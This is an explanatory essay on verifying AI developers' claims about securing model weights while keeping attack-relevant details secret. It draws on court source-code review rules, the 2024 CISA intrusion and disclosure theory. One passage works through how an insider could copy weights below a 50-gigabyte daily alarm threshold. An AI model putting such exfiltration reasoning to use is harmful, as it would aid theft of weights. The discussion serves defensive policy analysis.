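# Verifying an AI developer's security claims without exposing its sensitive security details

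## Security claims, the people who check them, and the reasons for secrecy

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators, customers and insurers have to decide how far to act on what these companies say about how well they guard their models. A security claim is a statement by a developer about its protections that could turn out to be true or false. For example, "Two people must approve every read of the model file" is a security claim because a single read with only one approval would show it to be false, whereas "We take security very seriously" is too vague to test.

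A developer's security claims are hard to check because the evidence that would satisfy a regulator, such as access records, system settings or reports of past break-in tests, can also help an attacker. Publishing everything is therefore a poor option, but so is taking the developer's word. Techniques from courts, accountancy and cryptography let an outsider learn whether a claim holds while most of the details stay hidden.

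### What developers protect

The model's weights are the most important asset to protect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. In practice, a trained model is a very large collection of these numbers stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

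A thief who copies a model's weights also leaves the developer's files unchanged, so the company can sincerely believe that nothing has happened.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists information security as one of four categories of risk that auditors should cover, and it mentions theft of user data as well as theft of a model. Tampering is also a concern, since someone who can alter the weights unnoticed may not need to steal them.

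### Developer, checker and relying party

A check involves a developer, a checker and a relying party. The developer makes the claim and holds nearly all the evidence, which the checker examines. The relying party acts on the result. For example, a regulator decides whether to open proceedings, or an insurer decides whether to write a policy. A regulator that sends its own inspectors is both checker and relying party. When the roles are separate, the relying party has to trust the checker's competence and honesty, as well as anything the checker accepted from the developer without verifying it.

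Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to grade how much auditors depend on information from the company. Auditors rely on it heavily at the lower levels, while at the highest level they can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. If they are right, any verdict a regulator receives today rests partly on the developer's good faith.

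The checker's bargaining position is also weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although a voluntary standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that its access to non-public models and its free use of the companies' computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. These cases involve tests of models rather than security, but a security checker would probably be in a weaker position, because it cannot even start unless the developer grants it access.

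### Reasons for secrecy

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to security are "legitimately confidential", and add that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. The Illinois act lets a developer redact parts of a document before publishing it to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Hiding the layout of a defence can protect anyone a stolen model might harm, whereas hiding a trade secret protects the company's lead over its competitors.

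A developer may also withhold details because they are embarrassing, a reason no statute lists. A reader cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph which reason applies. The Illinois act partly addresses this by requiring the developer to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits.

### Five kinds of claim

Security claims differ in what it would take to prove them false, and this determines which evidence is worth asking for.

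An existence claim is a claim that a control exists, such as a system that requires two approvals before anyone reads the weights. A checker can refute it by asking to see the system and finding none. It is the easiest kind of claim to confirm, because one working demonstration is enough, at least for that day. It is also the least useful, because a company can have an excellent control and not use it in most of the places that need it.

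A coverage claim is a claim that a security control applies to every system of a given kind, so a single system without the control refutes it. Suppose a developer lists 400 machines and a checker finds the control on all of them. This verifies the claim for the listed machines, but there may be others that are not on the list. The checker still lacks proof of completeness, the property that the evidence shown is all the relevant evidence there is. Evidence seldom proves its own completeness, so the checker must compare the list with a second source, such as purchase records or the electricity supply.

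An operation claim is a claim that the control worked throughout a period. It is false if there was a single deviation, meaning an item in which the control did not work as claimed. The checker usually arrives when most of the period is over and has to work from records that the developer kept. Seeing the control work during the visit is only weak evidence that it worked months earlier. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change.

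An absence claim is a claim that something never happened, for example that nobody has ever copied the weights without permission. A single such event refutes it. A clean record may mean that no theft occurred or that nobody noticed one, so it is only as reliable as the developer's ability to detect theft. Legal duties to report incidents only partly solve this problem. Under the Illinois act, unauthorised access to the weights or their removal counts as a "critical safety incident" only when it results in death or bodily injury. The other categories cover harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that causes injury, and deception by the model. If an employee copied the weights and never used them, the developer would seemingly have nothing to report. A lack of reports to the state agency is therefore poor evidence that the weights were never taken.

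A resistance claim is a claim that the protections would stop a given attacker. The attacker has to be specified, because defences that would stop a casual outsider may do little against an engineer with administrator rights or a foreign intelligence service. The claim concerns what would happen if someone tried, so a history without attacks is only weak evidence for it. One success by someone with the stated attacker's means refutes the claim, while a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not find a way in with the tools and time they had.

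One favourable instance is enough to prove an existence claim. It settles very little for the other four kinds of claim, because the checker wants to know whether there is an unfavourable instance somewhere. A developer can therefore easily mislead without lying by answering a question about coverage or operation with evidence of existence. For example, a screenshot of the approval page proves that the page exists, but not that every read of the weights went through it.

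### A claim about weights, in five parts

Consider a claim that a developer might well want to make: "No single employee can copy the flagship model's weights out of the company."

The word "can" makes this a resistance claim, so it may be false even if no employee has ever tried. The attacker is any one employee acting alone, and the claim may still be true if two employees could do it together. It is unclear whether an outsider with one employee's stolen password counts as a "single employee," and the parties would have to settle that before the check began.

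No single document could show that the claim holds, but a checker can make progress by splitting the claim into parts that each need their own evidence.

| Part | Statement | Kind of claim | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every copy of the weights sits on a listed machine. | Coverage | One copy elsewhere, such as a forgotten backup |
| B | Those machines run the approved configuration. | Coverage; also operation, if it is to hold all year | One listed machine with other software or settings |
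| C | Each read of the weights needs two people's approval. | Existence of the control, and coverage of every way to read the files | One way to read them with a single approval or none |
| D | Every exception last year was recorded and reviewed. | Operation; also absence of unrecorded exceptions | One exception without a record, or one record that nobody reviewed |
| E | A capable attacker could not get round A to D. | Resistance | One route that works |

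The parts depend on one another. If A is false, B and C may hold on the listed machines while an unguarded copy sits on another. C depends on B because software on the machines enforces the approval rule, and anyone who altered that software could switch the rule off. D is included because organisations make exceptions. If a server fails at night and an engineer needs immediate access, one person may for an hour have the power that the claim says nobody has.

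Even if A to D are all true on the day of the check, the claim could still be false. C requires two people to approve a read, but it doesn't limit what one of them does with the data once he has it. Or the second approver might get forty requests a day and approve them all without looking. Part E covers such gaps, including those nobody has thought of yet. It is therefore the hardest part to establish, and the evidence for it is more or less a list of what an attacker would like to know.

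### Hashes

Several of the techniques for checking A to D rely on a hash, a short digest of a file that changes if the file changes and from which the file cannot be computed. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file (even one that holds an entire model) into a string of 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are 2^256 possible strings, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two different files that share one.

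For part A, the developer computes the hash of its list of machines on 1 March and sends the regulator the 64 characters, from which the regulator learns nothing about the machines. In June a checker visits the developer, reads the list there, computes its hash and compares it with the regulator's copy. If the hashes match, the list is identical to the 1 March list. If somebody deleted a row in April, the hashes differ.

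A matching hash is no evidence that the original list was correct. If the developer left a machine off the list on 1 March, the incomplete list will still match its hash in June. A mismatch is not very informative either, because correcting a spelling and deleting a machine both produce one.

A hash also fails to hide a file whose contents are easy to guess. Although the file can't be computed from its hash, anyone can guess the contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. If the file contains only a six-digit number, an ordinary computer can try all million possibilities in about a second. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

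### Where the demand for checks comes from

Until recently, a developer could decide whether anyone checked its security claims. That began to change in the second half of 2026 in three ways, some much stronger than others.

The weakest is the accord that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. According to passages quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company is to engage an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is an operation claim. These controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and the quoted passages don't mention protecting weights from theft. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary,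 carries no penalties, names no supervising agency and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Separately, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessments, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes as reviews by outsiders with employee-like access.

The European Commission has firmer powers. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, including how providers safeguard their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese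 firms had received binding requests, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. A provider risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. However, the answers are still the developer's own statements, and the threat of a fine deters incomplete answers only to the extent that someone could discover what was missing.

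Illinois has gone furthest towards a regular check. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's act on 6 July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that no other state had yet required an annual independent audit of large developers. The audit requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it begins on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially followed this framework, so the company is audited against commitments it wrote itself. The act does not define "unreleased", so it is uncertain whether the duty extends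 to a flagship model that the public already uses over the internet while its weights stay in the company.

The act's rules on access show the conflict between checking and secrecy. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. It may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report covers any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the method of the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The developer must keep the full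 text while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the act's section on audits does not require it to show that text to either office.

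## Which security details help an attacker

An attack-relevant detail is information that would reduce the resources an attacker needs or raise the chance of success. Developers also keep trade secrets and embarrassing facts private, but these do not necessarily help an attacker. For example, a recipe for mixing training data would not help someone copy the finished weights.

The law professor Peter Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, argues that an organisation's incentives to disclose depend on two largely independent assessments, one of the effect on security and one of the effect on its competitive position. Proof that a document contains trade secrets therefore doesn't show that it would help an attacker. Details that are merely embarrassing are harder to separate from those that help an attacker. "Forty per cent of our engineers never finished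 the security training" is embarrassing, but an attacker could also infer from it that a fake login page has a good chance of working. A regulator can ask the developer to describe an attack that the detail would make easier. If the developer can't do so even in private, the detail probably wouldn't help an attacker.

### From general design to keys

The table runs roughly from the least harmful details to the most harmful.

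| Detail | Example | What an attacker gains | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General design | Each read of the weights needs two people's approval | Little, since most attackers would guess it | Years |
| Site-specific layout | Which servers hold the weights and which machines can reach them | A shorter search, with fewer chances for someone to notice | Until the developer rebuilds, often years |
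| Staff roles | The names of the people who approve reads | People to deceive, bribe or threaten | Until they change jobs |
| Detection thresholds | An alarm goes off when one account copies 50 gigabytes in a day | A way to stay below the alarm | Until the developer changes the setting |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | A backup server that still accepts an old password | A way in | Until the repair |
| Keys | The cryptographic key that unlocks the weights | The access itself | Until the developer replaces the key |

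Even a single number can help an attacker a lot. If the weights take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the attacker knows the threshold in the table, he can copy 49 gigabytes a day and have the whole model in 21 days without setting off the alarm. If he doesn't know the threshold, he has to guess, and he may not find out that he guessed wrong until somebody cuts off his access.

Keys can do the most harm if exposed, but a checker never needs to see one. He can watch an employee try to open a protected file with the key and without it. General design also poses little difficulty, since the developer can simply describe it. Checking conflicts with secrecy mostly over layouts, staff roles, thresholds and unrepaired weaknesses, because a checker needs these details to test claims about coverage, operation and resistance.

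### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who want more openness often cite the principle, from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (2005) says this has been standard practice in cryptography ever since. One advantage is that a leaked key is easy to replace, whereas a new design takes time and money.

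A regulator can use Kerckhoffs's principle against a developer that refuses to describe its defences at all. Two-person approval would be a poor control if it stopped working once outsiders had heard of it. But the principle covers less than people often claim. It concerns what a designer should rely on, and secrecy may still help a defence that doesn't rely on it. The principle also depends on the design being sound, and a company with hundreds of systems almost certainly has weaknesses that it has found but not yet repaired. Much of what protects a company is also neither a design nor a key. For example, the company can't replace the engineers who approve reads as often as it can change a password.

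*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered by leaves on the path to a house to show when hiding a defence works. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but others soon learn to walk round it. Firewalls, packaged software and encryption also face repeated attacks, so hiding how they work gains little, and in practice their owners hide only the passwords. A hidden camera is different, because a trespasser can come and go without ever learning where it is. Like the camera's location, detection thresholds can remain worth hiding even in a system that attackers probe every day.

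### Anderson and Swire on openness

In 2002 Anderson also proved that, under the standard assumptions of reliability growth theory (which models how testing and repair make software more reliable), making a system open helps attackers and defenders equally. In a simple version of the argument, testers tend to find the easy flaws first, so after *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding another flaw in the next hour is roughly *K/t*, where *K* is a constant. Suppose that publishing the source code makes everyone's search ten times as productive. The defenders' *t* hours of testing then achieve what 10*t* hours did before, which lowers the chance of finding another flaw to *K*/(10*t*) for each hour of searching at the old rate. But an attacker can now do ten of those hours' searching in one hour, so the attacker's hourly chance is 10 × *K*/(10*t*), which is still *K/t*.

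Anderson recalls that some people took this as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. In his original paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, he suggests that the model may help people to understand the cases in which something favours one side. Publishing a developer's attack-relevant details would mostly favour the attacker. The developer already knows where its servers are and who approves reads, so publishing these facts speeds up the attacker's search but not the developer's. The same is true of a weakness that the developer has found but not repaired.

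In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) separately considers how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Disclosure helps mainly defenders in his open-source case and mainly attackers in his military case. It helps both sides in his "information sharing" case and neither in his "public domain" case. The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to other people. Swire thinks these assumptions often fail. In a military setting, for instance, defenders can reliably recognise one another and a hierarchy can order improvements, so they have little need to disclose their defences publicly.

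An AI company guarding its own weights looks much like the military case. It can order changes to its own network, and hardly anyone outside runs a copy of that network and would benefit from the plans. The general design of its approval system may be closer to the open-source case, because other developers could copy it or point out a flaw. However, a regulator shouldn't assume that companies choose correctly which details to hide. Swire warned in a 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same.

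### The argument for a trade-off

The argument that checks are themselves dangerous has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking a security claim requires attack-relevant details.
2. Attack-relevant details help attackers.
3. Checkers can leak what they see, or lose it to a thief.
4. Therefore, more assurance for the regulator means more risk of a successful attack.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) analyse a similar problem between states, which they call the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. The monitoring has to be intrusive enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the arming state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman argue that this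 happened with Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

They also prove that if monitoring reveals nothing else of military use, an agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The severity of the trade-off depends partly on which other secrets are in the same place as what inspectors need to see. A developer has some control over this, for example by replacing employees' names with code numbers in the access records before a checker arrives.

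The analogy with arms control is weak because the monitoring state in the model is itself the potential attacker, so the damage is done as soon as it learns something useful. A regulator normally doesn't want to steal the weights, so the details it sees do harm only if someone leaks or steals them. A Chinese developer answering the European Commission may be less sure of the regulator's motives. The argument against domestic checks therefore depends heavily on the premise about leaks. The conclusion also leaves out that a checker may find a weakness that the developer then repairs, in which case the extra assurance could lower the risk.

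### Whether checking requires the details

Proponents of structured transparency argue that a checker need not receive the details. They want the relying party to learn the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, accept that a check that showed compliance and nothing else might involve no trade-off, but they add that past proposals often gave the verifier access to information not directly relevant to the agreement.

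Software may protect sensitive details better than human inspectors do. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that inspectors notice and remember all sorts of things, whereas both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will pass on only the agreed result. He cites a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code together before running it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks existing hardware for these secret computations is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

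Suppose a program reads a year of access records and tells the regulator only whether every read of the weights had two approvals. The names of servers and employees stay inside the company. But the program can't detect a read that nobody recorded. Nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether a capable attacker could get past all the controls, because the answer depends on attacks that nobody has thought of yet. So it seems that a regulator that trusts the records can check many operation claims, but almost no resistance claims, without seeing sensitive details.

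### Whether the details help attackers

There is some direct evidence that disclosing security details helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* empirically compares attacks on software flaws after full and after limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. The result is weaker evidence about one company's floor plan or staff list, because the study looked at software flaws.

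A detail is also less valuable to an attacker who already has it. Harack and colleagues note that an inspection does not reduce a state's security if foreign intelligence services already know everything it might accidentally reveal. Many engineers describe their jobs on public networking sites, so a developer that hides its staff list from the regulator may be protecting very little.

### The intrusion at CISA

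An incident in 2024 is a good test of the premise that checkers leak the details they are given. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had run a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists, and companies submitted their documents through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, a plant's vulnerability assessment might include the location of its security features, and its security plan might list the types of locks, alarms and cybersecurity controls. In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) added that the assessments might also mention a lack of training or insufficient resources. CISA therefore held, in one place, the kind of information about many companies that an attacker would want.

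Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into an Ivanti device that provided remote access to the system. The intruder installed a webshell, a program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA had issued an emergency directive about flaws in these Ivanti products on 19 January, and its director later wrote that the agency itself had "rapidly complied". CISA learned of the break-in from a security researcher and a supplier.

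Whether the intruder took anything is less clear. In April 2024, during the technical investigation, the Department of Homeland Security notified Congress that CISA had no evidence that anyone had removed data. But the old system gave CISA so little visibility that it "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence" (notice published by Senator Grassley, 2025). By June the investigation was over, and CISA reported no sign that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device or that data had left the system. The files were encrypted, and although copies of the keys were in the same environment, CISA maintained that the intruder could not have seen them. It still warned companies that the intruder might have accessed their security plans and the personal data of 506,191 people.

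The incident therefore doesn't prove that any security plan leaked, but it is good evidence that attackers can get dangerously close to a regulator's files, even when the regulator specialises in cybersecurity. The agency could also have reduced the risk by keeping fewer records. When the intruder got in, the system still held submissions dating from 2007 to July 2023. A checker who reads a plan at the plant and takes no copy cannot lose it in this way.

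Verification equipment can also leak sensitive information. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends extensively vetting and constraining devices that would intercept data passing between AI chips.

### Leakage through verdicts

Even if a checker keeps every detail secret, the verdict may help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman mention that a state's voluntary reports can let others infer things it did not disclose. A pass or a fail can likewise let an attacker infer details that the checker kept secret.

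Suppose a developer has 20 controls, one of which is broken, and an attacker tries one control a week in random order, with a 10% chance of being caught on each attempt. On average he needs ten and a half weeks to reach the broken control, and his chance of getting through it uncaught is about 40%. Then the regulator publishes one line: "14 May, two-person approval for backups: fail." The line doesn't describe how the control works, but the attacker now needs only one attempt, and his chance of getting through uncaught rises to 90%.

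The date matters because repairs take time. An attacker who reads the line on 15 May can expect the weakness to still be there, but by September it would probably be fixed. The regulator could wait for the repair before publishing, but a customer or insurer would rely on the broken control in the meantime. A difficult repair may take longer than the 30 days the Illinois act allows before publication, so the developer may have to redact the finding itself.

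Alternatively, the regulator could publish one verdict for all 20 controls. From "at least one control failed", an attacker learns that a search is worthwhile but not where to start. That verdict is also much less useful to an insurer, who can't tell whether the problem is an unguarded copy of the weights or a missing signature on a form. Publishing only the passes doesn't solve the problem, because if 19 controls are listed as passing, the attacker can work out which one failed. Cryptographic methods that hide the evidence don't solve it either, because the relying party still has to learn the verdict.

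## Sealed reading of source code in courts and legislatures

In a sealed review, a checker inspects evidence in a controlled place and may take little or nothing away. American courts have detailed rules for this because a company suing another over a patent or copyright often wants its experts to read the other side's source code, the text programmers write to create software.

The alternative to sealed review is to hand over copies in return for a promise of secrecy. In a lawsuit, a judge's protective order makes that promise enforceable, but it doesn't protect the copies from thieves. After a sealed review, a thief could steal at most notes and a few extracts from the checker. The checker still has to promise not to repeat what he remembers, so sealed review reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for trust.

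A guarded reading room protects bulk material much better than it protects short facts. A reader cannot memorise a million lines of code or a terabyte of weights, but can remember a 50-gigabyte alarm threshold, an approver's name or an unrepaired weakness.

### Delaware's default standard

The US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* applies when the two sides in a case have not agreed on their own rules. The owner of the code puts a single electronic copy on a password-protected computer that isn't connected to any network. The computer goes to an independent escrow agent, who keeps it for both sides and whose costs they share. If they can't agree on an agent, each side proposes names and the court chooses. Nobody from the owner's side may use the computer again during discovery, the stage before trial in which the sides obtain evidence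 from each other.

The other side may send two outside lawyers and two experts, after the owner has had notice and a chance to object. They may not print or copy any code unless the owner agrees or the court orders it.

The computer must have software for searching many files at once, comparing two files and viewing any file with line numbers. Readers need these tools because they seldom have time to read all the code. An expert who reads 1,000 lines an hour would need 300 hours to read an approval system with 300,000 lines of code. Searching for every line that opens the weights file takes seconds, and the expert can then concentrate on those lines.

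The owner also supplies a manifest listing the name, location and MD5 checksum of every source file and every executable file (a program that a computer can run) on the machine. MD5 is an older hashing method, and the readers can compute each checksum themselves. The manifest makes it hard to swap or remove a file during the review, but it does not prove that the owner supplied every file, because the owner wrote the list.

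MD5 also has a known flaw that lets someone who creates two different files give them the same checksum. The owner of the code could use this to prepare matching harmless and harmful versions, though the flaw is little help to an outsider trying to imitate an existing file. A regulator that borrows the Delaware rules should therefore ask for SHA-256 instead.

The last rule deals with missing files. If the court decides that they are an issue, the owner must add the build tools, which turn the source code into the working program, along with instructions. The readers can then try to build the program. If the code refers to a missing file, the build usually stops with an error that names the file. This checks completeness better than the manifest does, since the missing file shows up even if the owner left it off the list. But it covers only the files that the build needs. A settings file that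 the program reads after it starts, or a second program that does part of the work, could be missing without causing a build error.

### Experts, printouts and later work in California

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a template that the parties to a case can adapt. Its optional section on source code is weaker than the Delaware standard in one respect, because it has no escrow agent. The code sits on a secured computer without internet access, in a secured room at the office of the owner's lawyers or another place both sides accept. The template has more detailed rules than the Delaware standard on who may read the code and what may leave the room.

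Experts must not be past or current employees of either side or of a competitor. A side that wants to send an expert gives the owner of the code the expert's CV and the names of his current employer, everyone who has paid him for work in his field in the past five years, and the cases in which he has testified. The owner then has 14 days to object in writing, with detailed grounds. If the two sides can't settle the matter within a further seven days, the side that wants the expert may ask the court for permission. The owner must then prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need to show the expert the code.

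A similar rule would help a regulator, because a developer could otherwise reject every expert who knows the subject well. But the delays would be a problem, as the 14 days for objections alone are longer than SecureBio's whole time with OpenAI's Astra. A regulator could avoid the delay by having a list of experts approved before a review begins. It might also have to relax the ban on former employees, since many of the people who understand a frontier developer's systems have probably worked for one.

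Readers may request paper copies of limited portions of the code that are reasonably necessary for court filings, expert reports, depositions or trial, but not just to read the code on paper instead of on screen. If the owner objects to the amount requested, the readers, not the owner, must persuade the court. Readers must lock up the printouts and may not scan them.

Another optional section bars anyone who has seen highly confidential technical material from helping to draft or amend patent claims on the same subject until two years after the case ends. This keeps readers out of the work in which they would be most tempted to use what they saw. A regulator could likewise bar its checkers from working on a rival developer's security for two years. That would protect trade secrets quite well, but it wouldn't stop a checker from selling the details to a thief.

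The template also limits how much the owner can label as secret. It prohibits "mass, indiscriminate, or routinized designations", and the owner has to justify any label that someone challenges. A similar rule would make it harder for an AI developer to hide embarrassing facts by claiming that disclosing them would be dangerous.

### Disputes over notes and printing

Apple was involved in two early disputes about these rules. In *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc.* (2013), which the law firm K&L Gates summarises, the court let Apple require the readers to work and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple provided. They could not bring mobile phones, though Apple promised them a landline. The court refused to let them make electronic copies of the code and left them with the burden of justifying printouts.

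A year later Apple asked another Californian court to presume that any printing beyond 30 pages was excessive, and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10 per cent of the code, whichever was greater. The court rejected these numbers as arbitrary, according to K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc.*, and kept the "reasonably necessary" test. The total cap would have let a reader print all of a 240-page program, even if every page was sensitive.

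The case closest to AI security involved McAfee, a security software company. McAfee argued that its printed code needed special protection because its customers included hospitals, government agencies and the military. It asked for limits on printing, locked containers for carrying printouts, and a detailed log of who had received which pages. TVIIM, the company suing it, replied that a lawyer with a locked container would stand out and might attract thieves. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all three requests in its *Order Regarding 7/17/14 Joint Discovery Letter*, finding that McAfee had offered nothing "beyond mere speculation" to show that its code was at greater risk than other companies' code.

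The ruling shows that a court may expect even a security company to explain why the usual precautions are too weak. A regulator could reasonably expect the same of an AI developer that asks for stricter terms. The ruling doesn't mean that McAfee was wrong about the danger. TVIIM had not yet inspected anything, and the ordinary rules already restricted printing.

### Inspecting OpenAI's data and code

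Newspapers and authors have sued OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. To find out which works OpenAI used, they had to inspect its training data, so the parties adapted the rules for inspecting source code. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, sets out the terms for The New York Times and the Daily News.

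The inspection took place in a secure room at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or another secure location of OpenAI's choice. The inspectors worked on a secured laptop that could connect to a computer holding the data but not to unauthorised machines. They had to give five days' notice, show identification and sign a log each day. They could request extra software, subject to OpenAI's approval, and with notice they could run searches around the clock. Their notes could include file names, file sizes and the number of matches, but not training data. To take out an extract, they saved it in a folder called "Print Request", and OpenAI had seven business days to release it or object.

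OpenAI also had to provide a directory of the data in advance, but the order, unlike the Delaware standard, doesn't require a checksum for each file. The inspectors could presumably have computed checksums themselves, though these would reveal only changes made after their first visit. Later inspections may have followed different terms, because the judge issued a further order on the protocol in March 2025, as reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang issues Stipulated Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025).

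The two sides disagreed about how the first weeks went. In a joint letter to the judge on 1 November 2024, The New York Times and Daily News said that they had faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and had spent 27 person-days in the "sandbox" without being close to finishing. They accused OpenAI of refusing to install some of their software and of shutting down searches. OpenAI replied that the newspapers' consultants had apparently overloaded the file system with badly written searches, and that they had asked for hundreds of irrelevant tools, including some that didn't exist. OpenAI had also offered to run some of the searches. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, but they agreed that the inspectors had found millions of matches.

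The inspectors depended on the host much more than a reader of source code would, because there was so much data. OpenAI put it at several hundred terabytes. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to read 100 terabytes of text, so the newspapers could only run programs on the machines that OpenAI had set up. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two machines, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* described the erasure as an accident and reported that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work. The Delaware rule that keeps the owner away from the computer might have prevented the erasure, but an escrow agent would then have needed the skill and hardware to run such a large system.

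Other plaintiffs obtained different terms. A magistrate judge in California adopted a protocol for inspecting training data on a computer isolated from all networks, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a court in *Tremblay* ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset, had the parties file a plan for protecting the data under seal, and let OpenAI keep even the dataset's size secret.

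The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) in the authors' cases would also keep OpenAI's source code on a stand-alone computer. It would admit outside lawyers and up to three outside experts, who could print no more than 50 consecutive pages. They could write down the names of functions but not copy any line of code. This rule is sensible for protecting an algorithm, but it might not protect a weakness. A note that a function called "skipSecondApproval" exists contains no line of code but would still be useful to an attacker.

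A safe room also doesn't give anyone a right to use it. X and xAI, which are suing Apple and OpenAI, asked for OpenAI's source code to rebut a technical argument. In January 2026 a magistrate judge in Texas refused because the code was neither relevant to their claims nor proportional to the needs of the case, according to 9to5Mac. A regulator would similarly need a legal power to see the code, and would probably need to explain clearly which security claim the code would help to test.

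### Watching the reader

The code's owner has good reason to watch the readers, since one of them might photograph the screen, but watching also reveals what they are looking for. To limit this, the Northern District of California's template lets the owner watch only to prevent unauthorised recording, copying or transmission. The 2024 order for OpenAI's training data has the same limit and requires the watcher to stay outside the room. It also gives the inspectors an unmonitored room nearby, with internet access, where they can talk.

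These rules mention only visual monitoring, but a computer can record far more than a person watching through a window. Andrew Schulman, a consultant on software litigation, asks in *Source Code & Software Patents* whether the owner may also monitor the reader's screen, keystrokes, searches and opened files, but he gives no general answer. He notes that owners usually look through requested printouts before releasing them, which shows them what the reader considers important and may encourage readers to delay their requests until the last moment. Some owners also inspect handwritten notes.

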